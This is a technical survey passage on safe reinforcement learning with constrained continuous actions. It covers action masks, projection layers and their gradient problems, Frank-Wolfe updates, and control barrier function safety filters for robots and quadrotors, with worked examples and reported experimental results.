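Training on Walker2D took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with plain PPO, 2.7 times as long with the ray mask and 2.5 times as long with replacement. Stolz and colleagues left out the distributional mask because it would have taken about 170 times as long, or 60 hours instead of 21 minutes. Walker2D has the same feasible set in every state, so the ratios for the faster masks are lower than they would be on most safety problems. On the other tasks, the program had to compute a new set at each step, and training with the ray mask took between 3 and 19 times as long as with plain PPO.

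### Estimating Z instead of ignoring it

The 2025 follow-up replaces the constant Z with an estimate that depends on the policy's parameters. When the set of allowed actions is a box and the policy is a bell curve with independent coordinates, Z is exactly the product of the areas under the curve in each dimension. For other convex sets, Stolz and colleagues compute Z for a large box inside the set, for the smallest box around it, or for a weighted average of the two.

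Stolz and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on planar and 3D versions of Seeker with several obstacles, and on the planar quadrotor. Agents that ignored Z struggled to learn either Seeker task, whereas those with an estimate made clear progress. With PPO, a drifting Z causes the same problem as in discrete naive masking. SAC uses log-probabilities directly in its objective, so leaving out Z changes what it optimises. But with PPO on the quadrotor, agents that ignored Z did slightly better than those with estimates for non-box sets. The enclosing box often gave the highest returns even though it had the largest errors above two dimensions. Stolz and colleagues think that its overestimate of Z avoids numerical problems when the true value is tiny.

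SAC must also compute how a sampled action changes with the policy's parameters. Stolz and colleagues write the action as μ + Lε, where μ is the mean before truncation, L sets the spread, and ε is random noise from a truncated standard normal distribution. But the truncation limits move with μ. Holding ε fixed while differentiating therefore treats the action as moving one-for-one with μ. For the cart, a small increase in μ raises the truncated mean by only about 7% as much, so this shortcut would overstate the effect about fourteenfold.

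### Learning the map, or sampling one coordinate at a time

A neural network can also learn the map onto the feasible set. One option is a *normalising flow*, which is a chain of invertible steps. In a common design, each step leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them, together with the state, to compute how to shift and stretch the others. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) trains a flow on examples of feasible actions to turn random points in a box into feasible actions. It then freezes the flow and trains a policy to choose points in the box, with the gradient passing from the critic through the flow to the policy.

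A learned map is only approximate. For a two-joint arm, 99.98% of random points became feasible actions, but for a walking robot only 87% did, so FlowPG still projects infeasible outputs. The flow can also miss feasible actions. For Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it missed 22% of them. Accuracy on random points doesn't reliably predict accuracy in training, when the policy favours particular points. On Half Cheetah, 97% of random points became feasible actions, yet 61% of FlowPG's actions needed correction when Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025) trained it on a Half Cheetah task in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

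Their newer method, CV-Flows, needs no feasible examples. It trains the flow by minimising

λ · (size of the violation) − log |det J|

where J is the matrix of the flow's derivatives and λ is 1,000. The first term pushes outputs into the feasible set, and the second rewards the flow for spreading them out instead of crowding them into one corner. On eight robot tasks, between 0.01% and 5% of actions needed correction, with returns similar to those of projection methods. Alternatively, a designer can build the map analytically from the constraints, as *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) proposes.

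For linear constraints, a policy can satisfy the limits exactly by choosing one coordinate at a time. *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) does this for problems such as dividing money among assets. Suppose three shares must add up to 1, the second may not exceed 0.7 and the third may not exceed 0.6. Linear programs find the lowest and highest values of the first share that leave a valid choice for the others, here 0 and 1. The policy draws 0.3 from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over a bounded interval. The second share must now lie between 0.1 and 0.7. If the policy draws 0.5, the third share has to be 0.2. The log-probability of the whole action is the sum of the log-probabilities of the draws, so there is no need to compute the normalizing constant Z.

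Drawing the shares in sequence biases the policy toward giving the earlier ones more. If each share is uniform over its permitted interval and there are seven shares with no extra limits, the first averages 1/2, the second 1/4 and the last two 1/64 each. Winkel and colleagues correct this by choosing starting parameters that make the first policy nearly uniform over the whole feasible set. Learning was slower and ended in a worse policy without this correction. On three allocation tasks, the corrected method learned faster and reached higher returns than a projection method and five penalty-based or similar methods. Its main drawback is that every action requires solving a series of linear programs, which takes a lot of computation when there are many shares.

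### Sets with awkward shapes

The ray mask can explore badly even when the feasible set is convex. If the set is a rectangle 60 times as long as it is wide, and the original draws are spread evenly over a square, the mask puts 94% of them in the middle tenth of the rectangle. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*, Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this point accumulation. They fit an ellipsoid to each shape and stretch the directions of the rays to match, which removes the crowding in the rectangle example. In simulated robot table tennis, their method learned faster and performed better than earlier combinations of reinforcement learning and optimal control.

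*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the ray mask from convex sets to star-shaped sets, in which a straight line from the centre to any feasible point stays inside the set. Feasible sets made of separate pieces are harder to handle. A flow is a continuous map, so it can't turn one box into two disconnected regions without also producing infeasible actions between them. Truncation can handle this case by choosing a piece with probability proportional to its share of Z and then sampling inside it.

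Sometimes the feasible set is defined only by a program that returns yes or no for a given action, such as a collision checker. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a checker with a policy that builds each action from a feasible starting point in a series of small moves. If a move would leave the feasible set, the method shortens it. On a simulated arm, this raised the share of safe steps from 78% to 100%. The arm completed 11 of 30 trials, compared with 13 without the safeguard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Generating each batch of 20 actions took 1.35 seconds instead of 0.07.

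The other masks need an explicit feasible set, which can require a lot of computation. Stolz and colleagues solve an optimisation problem in every state for the quadrotors, to find the largest zonotope of inputs that keeps the aircraft inside a control invariant set. A zonotope that fits the true safe set more closely leaves the agent more safe actions but takes longer to compute, and the extra time can exceed what plain PPO would need to gather more samples.

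## What does projection do to the gradient?

Masks for continuous actions rely on an explicit description of the feasible set, such as its centre or its generators. Projection needs only the constraints and a solver. When the policy proposes an action u, the program finds

Π(u) = the feasible action v that minimises ½‖v − u‖²

and the system executes Π(u). With linear constraints this is a quadratic program, a standard problem that solvers handle quickly. For a single linear limit there is a simple formula. If the feasible set is the half-plane u₁ ≤ 1, the projection lowers u₁ to 1 whenever it is larger and leaves u₂ alone, so (3, 0) becomes (1, 0).

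The nearest feasible action is not always the best feasible one. Suppose the value of an action is −(u₁ − 2)² − 4(u₁ + u₂ − 2)². The best action overall is (2, 0), and its projection onto the half-plane u₁ ≤ 1 is (1, 0), which has value −5. But (1, 1) is also feasible and has value −1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) concludes that projection generally spoils the result of Q-learning, and recommends searching for the feasible action with the highest Q-value instead. A policy network that outputs an action directly does not do this search, so it has to learn with the projection in place.

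*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) made projection the last step of a policy for robot reaching tasks, in simulation and on a real robot. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) added a similar "safety layer" to DDPG, an off-policy algorithm whose policy is deterministic (it outputs one action per state instead of a distribution). In one task, a spaceship flies along a corridor. The layer at first steered it away from the walls, but intervened less often as the agent learned the manoeuvres during training. Other policies still rely on the projection at the end of training, because it removes the part of the gradient that would teach them to stay inside the limits.

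### Why different proposals become the same action

If a ray points outwards from a straight edge of the feasible set, at right angles to the edge, every proposal on the ray has the same nearest feasible point, which is where the ray starts. In the half-plane x ≤ 1, for example, (1.1, 0), (3, 0) and (50, 0) all become (1, 0). At a corner, a whole wedge of proposals projects to the same point. If both coordinates must lie between −1 and 1, every proposal with both coordinates above 1 becomes (1, 1).

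The outward directions from which projection returns to a given boundary point form that point's *normal cone*, which is a single ray on a straight edge and a wedge at a corner. This causes action aliasing, in which all proposals in the same normal cone produce the same executed action. They therefore have the same expected reward and the same effect on later states, however far outside the limit they were.

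To see the effect on learning, suppose the policy proposes (3, 0) and the value of an executed action is

Q(u) = −(u₁ − 0.5)² − (u₂ − 1)²

The best action, (0.5, 1), is feasible. At the executed action, (1, 0), the gradient of Q is (−1, 2), which correctly points towards a smaller u₁ and a larger u₂. But training adjusts the proposal, so the chain rule multiplies this gradient by the Jacobian of the projection (the matrix of its derivatives). Its rows here are [0, 0] and [0, 1], because a small change in the proposed u₁ does not change the executed action. The result is (0, 2), so updates raise only u₂ and stop when it reaches 1. The policy keeps proposing (3, 1), and the system keeps executing (1, 1), which has value −0.25, compared with 0 for the best action.

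Lin, Hung and colleagues call this the *zero-gradient problem* in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021). They expect it to be worst early in training, when proposals are likely to be far from the feasible set. If the action has only one coordinate, an infeasible proposal gets no gradient at all.

Gros and colleagues derive the Jacobian for the general case. If the feasible set has flat faces, it is

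M = NNᵀ

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions in which the executed action can still move without leaving the limits it touches. At a corner that blocks every direction, M is zero. A curved boundary also weakens the gradient along the edge. If the feasible set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal lies 3 from its centre, moving the proposal around the centre moves the executed action only a third as far, so only a third of the gradient in that direction remains.

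Leaving M out biases the gradient, and Gros and colleagues recommend including M. In the half-plane example, however, the biased gradient (−1, 2) would do better, because it would move the proposal back across the boundary and on to (0.5, 1). The biased gradient causes trouble when the best action is infeasible. If the optimum were at (2, 1), the first component would be 2, and every update would push the proposal further out without changing the executed action. In a neural network, those updates would also change weights that determine the actions in other states.

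### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two places to put the projection. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm has no access to it. The replay buffer stores the proposal (3, 0), and the critic learns the value of proposing it. If the projection is the last layer of the policy network, the critic learns the values of executed actions, and the gradient passes back to the proposal through M.

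With a perfect critic, both placements lose the same part of the gradient in the half-plane example. When the projection is in the policy, M removes it. When the projection is in the environment, every proposal with u₁ above 1 has the value −0.25 − (u₂ − 1)², which does not depend on u₁, so the gradient at (3, 0) is again (0, 2). But real critics are smooth approximations fitted to data from both sides of the boundary, so some of the slope on the feasible side can extend past the boundary and pull the proposal back. This cannot happen when the projection is in the policy, because the zeros in M remain exact however inaccurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm in that case.

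Even a learned critic can become so flat across actions that training stalls. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, put a safety filter based on a control barrier function in the environment while SAC learned to balance a pole on a cart. Four of ten runs never learned, with returns of 8 to 32, against about 136 for the rest. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

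Some implementations mix the two placements by training the critic on executed actions but computing its gradient at the proposed action. Whenever the projection changes the proposal, that gradient is taken at a point where the critic has no training data. Lin and colleagues attribute the slow learning of two projection baselines on a small bike-sharing problem to such inaccurate gradients.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that every state has the same optimal value whether the projection is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. In both cases, the agent observes a state and proposes an action, which is projected and then executed. Because projection leaves feasible actions unchanged, an agent with the projection in its environment can also copy any feasible policy by proposing the same actions. The placement can still affect which policy training finds.

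### Policies that draw their actions at random

For the cart, projection puts 84% of the probability on a force of exactly 1. The executed force then has no ordinary density, so it has no ordinary log-probability to differentiate. Gros and colleagues show that multiplying the score of the original draw by the advantage of the executed action still gives an unbiased gradient. If the cart draws −2 and executes 1, the score with respect to the mean is −2. Computing the score at the executed force would instead give 1 and move the mean in the opposite direction.

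An algorithm with the projection in its environment follows this rule automatically, because the draw is the only action available to it. Markgraf and colleagues prove a stronger result for stochastic policies whose critic estimates only the value of the state, as in the on-policy algorithm advantage actor-critic (A2C). The two placements give identical updates at every step if training starts from the same parameters.

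Random draws also reduce the zero-gradient problem, since some of them land inside the feasible set. If the cart's reward is −(force − 1.7)², the expected gradient with respect to the mean is the feasible mass, Z, times the average slope of the reward among feasible draws. With the mean at 0, this is about 0.086, which moves the mean in the right direction. With the mean at −3, it is only 0.00003, so a policy that starts far outside the limits still hardly learns. Aliasing also adds noise, because draws of −2 and 0.9 earn the same reward but have scores of −2 and 0.9.

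With deterministic policies, the update depends on where the projection is applied, because algorithms such as DDPG and TD3 compute the policy's gradient through a critic that takes either the proposed action or its projection as input.

### How to pull proposals back

If the projection is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

w‖u − Π(u)‖²

where w sets its strength. Proposals that lead to the same executed action now have different values, because those further out cost more. At (3, 0) with w = 1, the penalty adds −4 to the first component of the gradient, which becomes (−4, 2). Kushwaha and Biron revived all four of their stalled runs with w = 0.3, after scaling each action coordinate by half its range. With w = 1, one run recovered only partially. When they kept the penalty but trained the critic on executed actions, one run in ten still stalled.

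A reward penalty cannot repair the gradient when the projection is in the policy, because the critic's gradient still passes through M. An alternative is to add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss, which Markgraf and colleagues call a *per-sample loss*. Minimizing it moves the proposal toward the projected action, along the direction that M removes. But the updates shrink as the proposal approaches the boundary. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so u₁ goes from 3 to 2.6 to 2.28 and approaches 1 without crossing it. The system still executes (1, 1). The per-sample loss is therefore sufficient when the best feasible action is on the boundary, but not when it is inside the feasible set.

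Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the *penalty critic*, which takes the proposed action as input and predicts the discounted sum of present and future penalties. The policy is then updated with both the reward gradient, which passes through the projection, and the penalty critic's gradient, which bypasses it. Because the predicted sum includes penalties for later corrections, the penalty critic's gradient can push the policy towards actions well inside the feasible set if they lead to states where the projection seldom changes the action. In demonstrations with a single fixed state, the per-sample loss moved the policy only to the boundary of the feasible set, whereas the penalty critic moved it into the interior.

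An approximate critic probably helps here too. All proposals on the same outward ray lead to the same future, so their values under a perfect penalty critic would differ only by the present penalty, whose gradient fades at the boundary just as that of the per-sample loss does. A smooth network can extend some of the slope from the feasible side across the boundary.

### Four tasks, two algorithms

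Markgraf and colleagues tested these variants on four tasks. Two were balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a planar quadrotor. In the third, a point robot had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. In the fourth, the agent ran a home's battery and heat pump, trading off electricity costs against indoor temperature. They trained each variant seven times, evaluated every policy on ten random seeds, and tried values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for w.

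The table gives the average return with TD3. For each remedy, it shows the return at the best of the four weights, so the comparison slightly favors the remedies over the plain versions.

| Placement and remedy | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
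| Policy, per-sample loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, projection in the environment did clearly better than projection in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several runs with projection in the policy never converged, as expected if M blocks the gradient. Both remedies for projection in the policy improved the average return on all four tasks. The per-sample loss did better in navigation, where an obstacle blocks the direct route and the best feasible action usually lies on the boundary. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks, where reward and safety are more closely aligned.

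Results varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of about 20 points in navigation, so the smaller differences mean little. Markgraf and colleagues conclude from statistical tests that at least one of the remedied policy variants matched or beat the penalised environment on every task.

The reward penalty also changed how much the TD3 agent depended on the filter. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. On the energy task, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 because the policy had learned to avoid corrections at the expense of the task.

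With A2C, the plain versions of both placements gave the same returns, as expected from the proof. The effect of the remedies depended on the task and the weight. On the pendulum, the plain agent scored −177. A reward penalty raised this to −25 with a weight of 0.5, but only to −156 with a weight of 2. The per-sample loss, applied to the mean of the distribution, gave between −7 and −8 at every weight. In navigation, every remedy made A2C worse. The plain agent scored −19.5, while a penalty with weight 2 lowered the score to −56.1 and raised the number of interventions per episode from 57 to 100.

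Projection can also speed up learning when feasible actions tend to be good ones. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, projection in the environment raised PPO's return on a quadrotor balancing task from −1,710 to −402, because it guided exploration towards the upright position. But SAC's return on a pendulum task fell from −14 to −1,083 as its critic diverged.

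The same experiments included an algorithm that trains in a differentiable simulator, where the gradient passes from the reward through the physics and the projection to the policy. Its return on the quadrotor was −157 without projection and −333 with it, and adding a squared-distance loss restored performance to about the original level. On the pendulum, which has one action coordinate, one run in ten got stuck without projection, two with projection, and one with projection and the loss. The direction of the change fits the theory, but ten runs are too few to establish such a small difference.

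### Frank-Wolfe updates

The other remedies add a pull to a damaged gradient. Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection at all. They use the Frank-Wolfe method, a way of improving a point inside a convex set without stepping outside it. Suppose the policy again proposes (3, 0), but the feasible set is now a box with u₁ between −2 and 1 and u₂ between −3 and 3. One update works as follows:

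1. Project the proposal, which gives (1, 0).
2. Compute the critic's gradient at that point, which is (−1, 2).
3. Find the feasible action that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient. Here it is the corner (−2, 3).
4. Move a small fraction of the way from the projected action to that corner. A tenth of the way gives (0.7, 0.3).
5. Use (0.7, 0.3) as a target, and adjust the network by one gradient step so that its proposal moves from (3, 0) towards the target.

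The target is always feasible because a straight line between two points of a convex set stays inside the set. It also lies inside the boundary, so the proposal can cross into the interior. Without constraints, the procedure reduces to ordinary DDPG.

Lin and colleagues prove convergence when there are finitely many states and the policy stores a separate action for each. They measure progress by the *Frank-Wolfe gap*, the improvement still available within the feasible set, as estimated from the gradient. The policy never gets worse from one iteration to the next, and the smallest gap so far shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of iterations. The proof assumes accurate values and smooth rewards and dynamics, and it does not cover neural networks.

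They tested the network version with five seeds per task against three other forms of DDPG. One projected the actions, one also penalised the distance, and one used OptLayer as a differentiable last layer. The tasks were distributing 150 bikes among five stations, routing traffic through a communication network, and controlling two simulated robots, a two-joint arm (Reacher) and a runner (Half Cheetah). The table shows average returns at the end of training.

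| Method | Bikes | Network | Reacher | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe | −15,132 | 13,771 | −4.8 | 6,513 |
| Projection | −16,123 | 1,514 | −11.2 | 2,747 |
| Projection, distance penalty | −16,123 | 9,010 | −8.7 | 3,065 |
| OptLayer | −16,686 | 1,668 | −7.3 | 1,399 |

In the bike-sharing task, Lin and colleagues also measured the gradient on both sides of OptLayer. The gradient with respect to the layer's output was never zero, but the gradient with respect to its input was close to zero for most of training, so the layer was removing the signal. The network trained with Frank-Wolfe also learned to stay mostly within the limits. On Half Cheetah, only 3% of its proposed actions were infeasible, compared with more than 75% for PPO and SAC with projection.

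These results are strong evidence against a plain projection layer. They don't show whether Frank-Wolfe beats a layer with a per-sample loss or a penalty critic, because Lin and colleagues tested neither and Markgraf and colleagues didn't test Frank-Wolfe.

### The cost of differentiating the projection

With TD3, moving the projection from the environment into the policy made training take 3.6 times as long in navigation, about 6 times as long on the pendulum and about 12 times as long on the other two tasks. Training slowed because the program had to differentiate the solver's answer and project the next action whenever it computed a target for the critic. The increase was smallest in navigation because the program already had the feasible set and only had to find the nearest point in it. On the other tasks, the solver had to ensure that every possible next state would be in a safe set.

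These multiples are in addition to the time spent solving a projection at every step, which is considerable by itself. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients*, projection in the environment made training on the pendulum take 4.5 times as long with PPO and 4.8 times as long with SAC.

Both sets of experiments used general-purpose software for differentiable optimisation, and specialised layers should be faster. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes a projection layer that an engineer can attach to any network. It runs a chosen number of solver iterations to find the projected output, then solves a separate system of equations to obtain the gradient. Markgraf and colleagues expect layers of this kind to narrow the gap in computing time. But a faster solver doesn't change the projection's Jacobian, so the policy would still need a per-sample loss or a penalty critic.

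## Where does a control barrier function get its safe set, and should the policy train with the filter on?

Projection needs a feasible set of actions. A torque limit defines one directly, but "don't hit the wall" is a rule about states. A *control barrier function* turns such a rule into a limit on the current action that will keep the system away from the wall later.

### From safe states to safe actions

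A control barrier function starts from a control invariant set, a region of states that the system never has to leave. Suppose a cart moves along a rail towards a wall at x = 1, and the policy sets its velocity u, so dx/dt = u. The positions x ≤ 1 form a control invariant set because the cart can always stop by choosing u = 0.

If the policy sets the acceleration instead, and the brakes can slow the cart by at most 1 unit of speed per second, some of those positions are no longer safe at every speed. At x = 0.9 and a speed of 1, the cart needs 0.5 units of distance to stop, but the wall is only 0.1 away. The cart can avoid the wall only if its stopping distance, v²/2, is at most 1 − x. The states that meet this condition form the *maximal* control invariant set, the set of all states from which the cart can stay safe forever.

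A barrier function h describes such a set by its sign. In the usual convention, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) follow in *CBF-RL*, h(x) is at least 0 inside the set and negative outside. (Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) reverse the signs in *FAITH*.) The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the limit on how fast h can fall tightens as the system approaches the boundary, and h can't fall any further once it reaches 0. With α(h) = 2h, the condition implies that h·e^(2t) never decreases, because its derivative is e^(2t)(dh/dt + 2h). So h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−2t), which is nonnegative if h(0) is.

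Many mechanical systems are *control-affine*, meaning that the input enters their equations linearly: dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. By the chain rule, dh/dt is then also linear in u, and the barrier condition becomes

a · u ≥ b, with a = g(x)ᵀ∇h and b = −α(h) − ∇h · f(x)

In any given state, a and b are fixed, so the permitted inputs form a half-space. The safety filter projects the proposal onto this half-space by solving a quadratic program. With one barrier and no other limits, the solution is

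u_safe = u if a · u ≥ b, and u + (b − a · u) a / ‖a‖² otherwise

For the speed-controlled cart with h = 1 − x and α(h) = 2h, a is −1 and b is −2(1 − x), so the speed may not exceed 2(1 − x). At x = 0.9, the filter cuts a proposed speed of 1 to 0.2. At x = 0.99, the limit is 0.02, so the cart keeps approaching the wall without reaching it.

Software applies each input for a whole time step, which can break this guarantee. A speed of 0.2 held for 0.6 seconds would move the cart from 0.9 to 1.02. For curved barriers, Yang and colleagues bound the error from the time step and show that it approaches zero as the step shrinks. They consider steps of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough.

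### Finding the barrier function

The choice h = 1 − x doesn't work for the cart with an acceleration input. Its derivative is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the barrier condition puts no limit on the input. A common repair applies the condition twice. Define ψ = dh/dt + 2h and require dψ/dt ≥ −2ψ, which gives

u ≤ 4(1 − x) − 4v

This limit does not depend on how strong the brakes are. At x = 0.5 and v = 0.9, both h and ψ are positive, but the filter requires an acceleration of −1.6 or lower and the brakes can only reach −1. The filter has no solution, although full braking would stop the cart safely at x = 0.905.

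Zhang and colleagues show how much this matters in a similar system, where the reward pulls the policy towards the edge of the permitted positions. They trained PPO through a filter that treated speed as directly controllable. With a cautious α of 0.5h, 99.95% of episodes were safe and the return was −241. With an α of 3h, no episode was safe. A barrier built from the true stopping distance kept every episode safe with a return of −219.4, very close to the best possible.

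More complicated systems have no simple formula for the stopping distance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the maximal set on a grid of states by working backwards from the violations. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six. A hand-built barrier function takes less computation but, as Schoellig and colleagues note, generally covers only part of the maximal set. A *predictive safety filter* searches for a backup trajectory at every step instead of computing the set. The trajectory must start with an action close to the proposal and end in a small region known to be safe, such as a standstill.

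A barrier filter also needs a model of the dynamics, since a and b depend on f and g. Kushwaha and Biron learned theirs from data and tightened the barrier condition by a margin meant to cover 95% of the prediction errors. On simulated quadrotors, the margin covered as little as 3% of the errors once reinforcement learning produced policies unlike the one that collected the data. The original motor commands had varied so little on their own that the fitted model gave the effect of one of the four motors the wrong sign. Collecting data with larger random variations in the commands raised typical coverage to between 88% and 96%.

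### When the filter has no solution

Two barriers can each leave room for a safe input and still conflict. Suppose a robot sets its own velocity (u₁, u₂) in a plane, and its motors limit each component to between −1 and 1. Two other robots chase it from behind, one on each side, at a speed of 1.2 and a distance of 0.1. With α(h) = 2h, the two barrier conditions are

0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ ≥ 1

0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂ ≥ 1

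The velocity (1, 1) satisfies the first inequality, and (1, −1) satisfies the second. But adding the two inequalities gives 1.2u₁ ≥ 2, so the robot would need a forward speed of at least 1.67 to satisfy both.

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) state the general test in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*. Linear limits are compatible unless some weighted sum of them cancels the input and leaves a contradiction. Here, combining 1.2u₁ ≥ 2 with the motor limit gives the contradiction 1.2 ≥ 2. They also prove that barriers never conflict if they keep each of several independently controllable outputs between a lower and an upper bound, but this result requires unlimited inputs. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which checking the corners of a region of states proves that the barriers are compatible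 throughout it.

The usual remedy is a *slack variable* s, which lets the filter relax a barrier condition, with a penalty for doing so. The form of the penalty affects whether the filter violates the condition unnecessarily. Suppose the filter for the speed-controlled cart minimises ½(u − 1)² plus the penalty on s. At x = 0.9, a linear penalty with any weight above 0.8 still gives a speed of exactly 0.2, but a quadratic penalty of 50s² gives 0.208, a small violation. Kushwaha and Biron use a linear penalty for this reason.

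Slack ensures that the filter returns an answer, but the answer may be unsafe. In one task, a robot running along a corridor had to turn before it could push away from a wall, and a filter that looks one step ahead can't plan that turn. The filter used slack on 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16% for an unfiltered policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier. Increasing the margin only made the filter use more slack.

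A backup controller avoids the empty set by always keeping one tested option. One filter in Oh and colleagues' experiments simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy. If the simulated robot stops without a violation, the filter passes the action; otherwise, it executes the fallback. This works as long as the robot starts from a state where the fallback is safe and the simulation is accurate.

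Sometimes no controller can prevent a violation, for example after someone pushes a robot hard towards a bystander. Zhang and colleagues train a network that corrects actions to minimise the size of the correction plus a heavily weighted prediction of the worst future harm. If no action is safe, the harm term dominates and the network outputs roughly the least harmful action. In simulation, a humanoid learned to fall away from the protected area. It stayed clear in 85.5% of episodes, against 84.5% for the best barrier filter, a gap within sampling error. Its return was 80 instead of 116 because it gave up its balance more readily.

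### Training with the filter on

Oh and colleagues prove that training through a filter need not lower the best return a safe policy can reach. They call an action safe if every state it might lead to lies in the maximal control invariant set. A *perfect* filter outputs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every episode starts inside the maximal set, that the filter, dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded. It then establishes three results:

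- The system never leaves the maximal set during training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter on, provided its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
- If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any always-safe policy can achieve.

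The third result follows from comparing the equations for the optimal value of a state. With the filter on, the agent maximises over all proposals, but only the filter's output affects the reward and the next state. Those outputs are exactly the safe actions, because the filter leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The two problems therefore have the same equation, and discounting gives it only one solution.

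Barrier filters are seldom perfect in this sense. If the speed-controlled cart has a top speed of 1, it takes about 2 seconds to get from 0.5 to 0.99 under the filter with α(h) = 2h. A perfect filter would let it drive at full speed and stop just before the wall, which takes about half a second. The same proof still works if "safe" means "permitted by the barrier condition", so training can reach the best policy that obeys that condition. That policy loses return because α restricts its actions more than safety requires.

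In experiments with a simulated car, the rollout filter allowed no violations while the task policies trained, and their returns matched or exceeded those of plain SAC and a constrained algorithm. The violation count excludes any violations during the 2 million simulated steps that trained the fallback policy. Each task policy trained for 100,000 to 150,000 steps.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the optimum. In Kushwaha and Biron's stalled pole-balancing runs, the best safe policy still existed, but SAC's critic was flat, so it gave the policy no direction in which to improve.

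Researchers also disagree about whether the critic should learn from the action the policy proposed or the one executed after filtering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action because it caused the outcome. Kushwaha and Biron got the same results either way on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, one run with an executed-action critic stalled and broke a limit in 92% of its episodes. Executed-action training also took about six times as long because the filter had to run for every learning target.

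### Adding the filter only after training

A filter that corrects actions one at a time can make a good plan fail. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar. The filter removes the part of the robot's velocity that points at the pillar. Here that is the whole velocity, so the robot stops in front of the pillar. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) list such unwanted resting points and endless cycles among the side effects of barrier filters. For linear systems, they remove stable resting points of this kind by optimising the controller and the filter together.

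A policy that trains with the filter on can learn to adapt to it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the filter from the policy's training but kept it for testing, the return on a driving task fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. On a simpler position-control task, the return fell from −220.6 to −230.5. The policy and filter normally learn together, but a new policy trained with an already trained and frozen filter reached a return of 18.5 on the driving task. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the policy adapting to the filter. Each condition had only three seeds, but the gap on the driving task is large.

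In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this adaptation as learning to "cooperate with the filter". They trained four-legged robots to race past each other to a touchdown line. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies trained through the filter won 76.5% of their simulated games. Four other methods trained policies without the filter. Adding it only for the games raised their safe rates by 3 to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points, and the best reached only 53.5%. In a second game, with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training reduced the win rates of three of the four methods, in one case from 68% to 46%. The filter was a learned approximation, and policies trained with it still committed a violation in about a tenth of games.

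Results from Kushwaha and Biron suggest that a policy can often adapt to the limit without training through the filter. They added barrier filters to trained policies and adjusted the margins until a statistical test bounded the share of unsafe episodes at 5%. On pole balancing and quadrotors, the filter barely reduced return. On two running robots with a speed limit, it cut plain SAC's return from 7,267 to 543, because SAC had learned to run much too fast. Policies trained with a speeding penalty fell only from 2,720 to 2,337. Policies trained through the filter did worse than the penalized ones, averaging about 1,100 once their margins met the same test.

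### Removing the filter after training

Running the filter at deployment takes computing time and accurate sensing. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available per step, while a policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. But the filter's guarantee covers only the corrected actions and, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, does not extend to the unfiltered policy.

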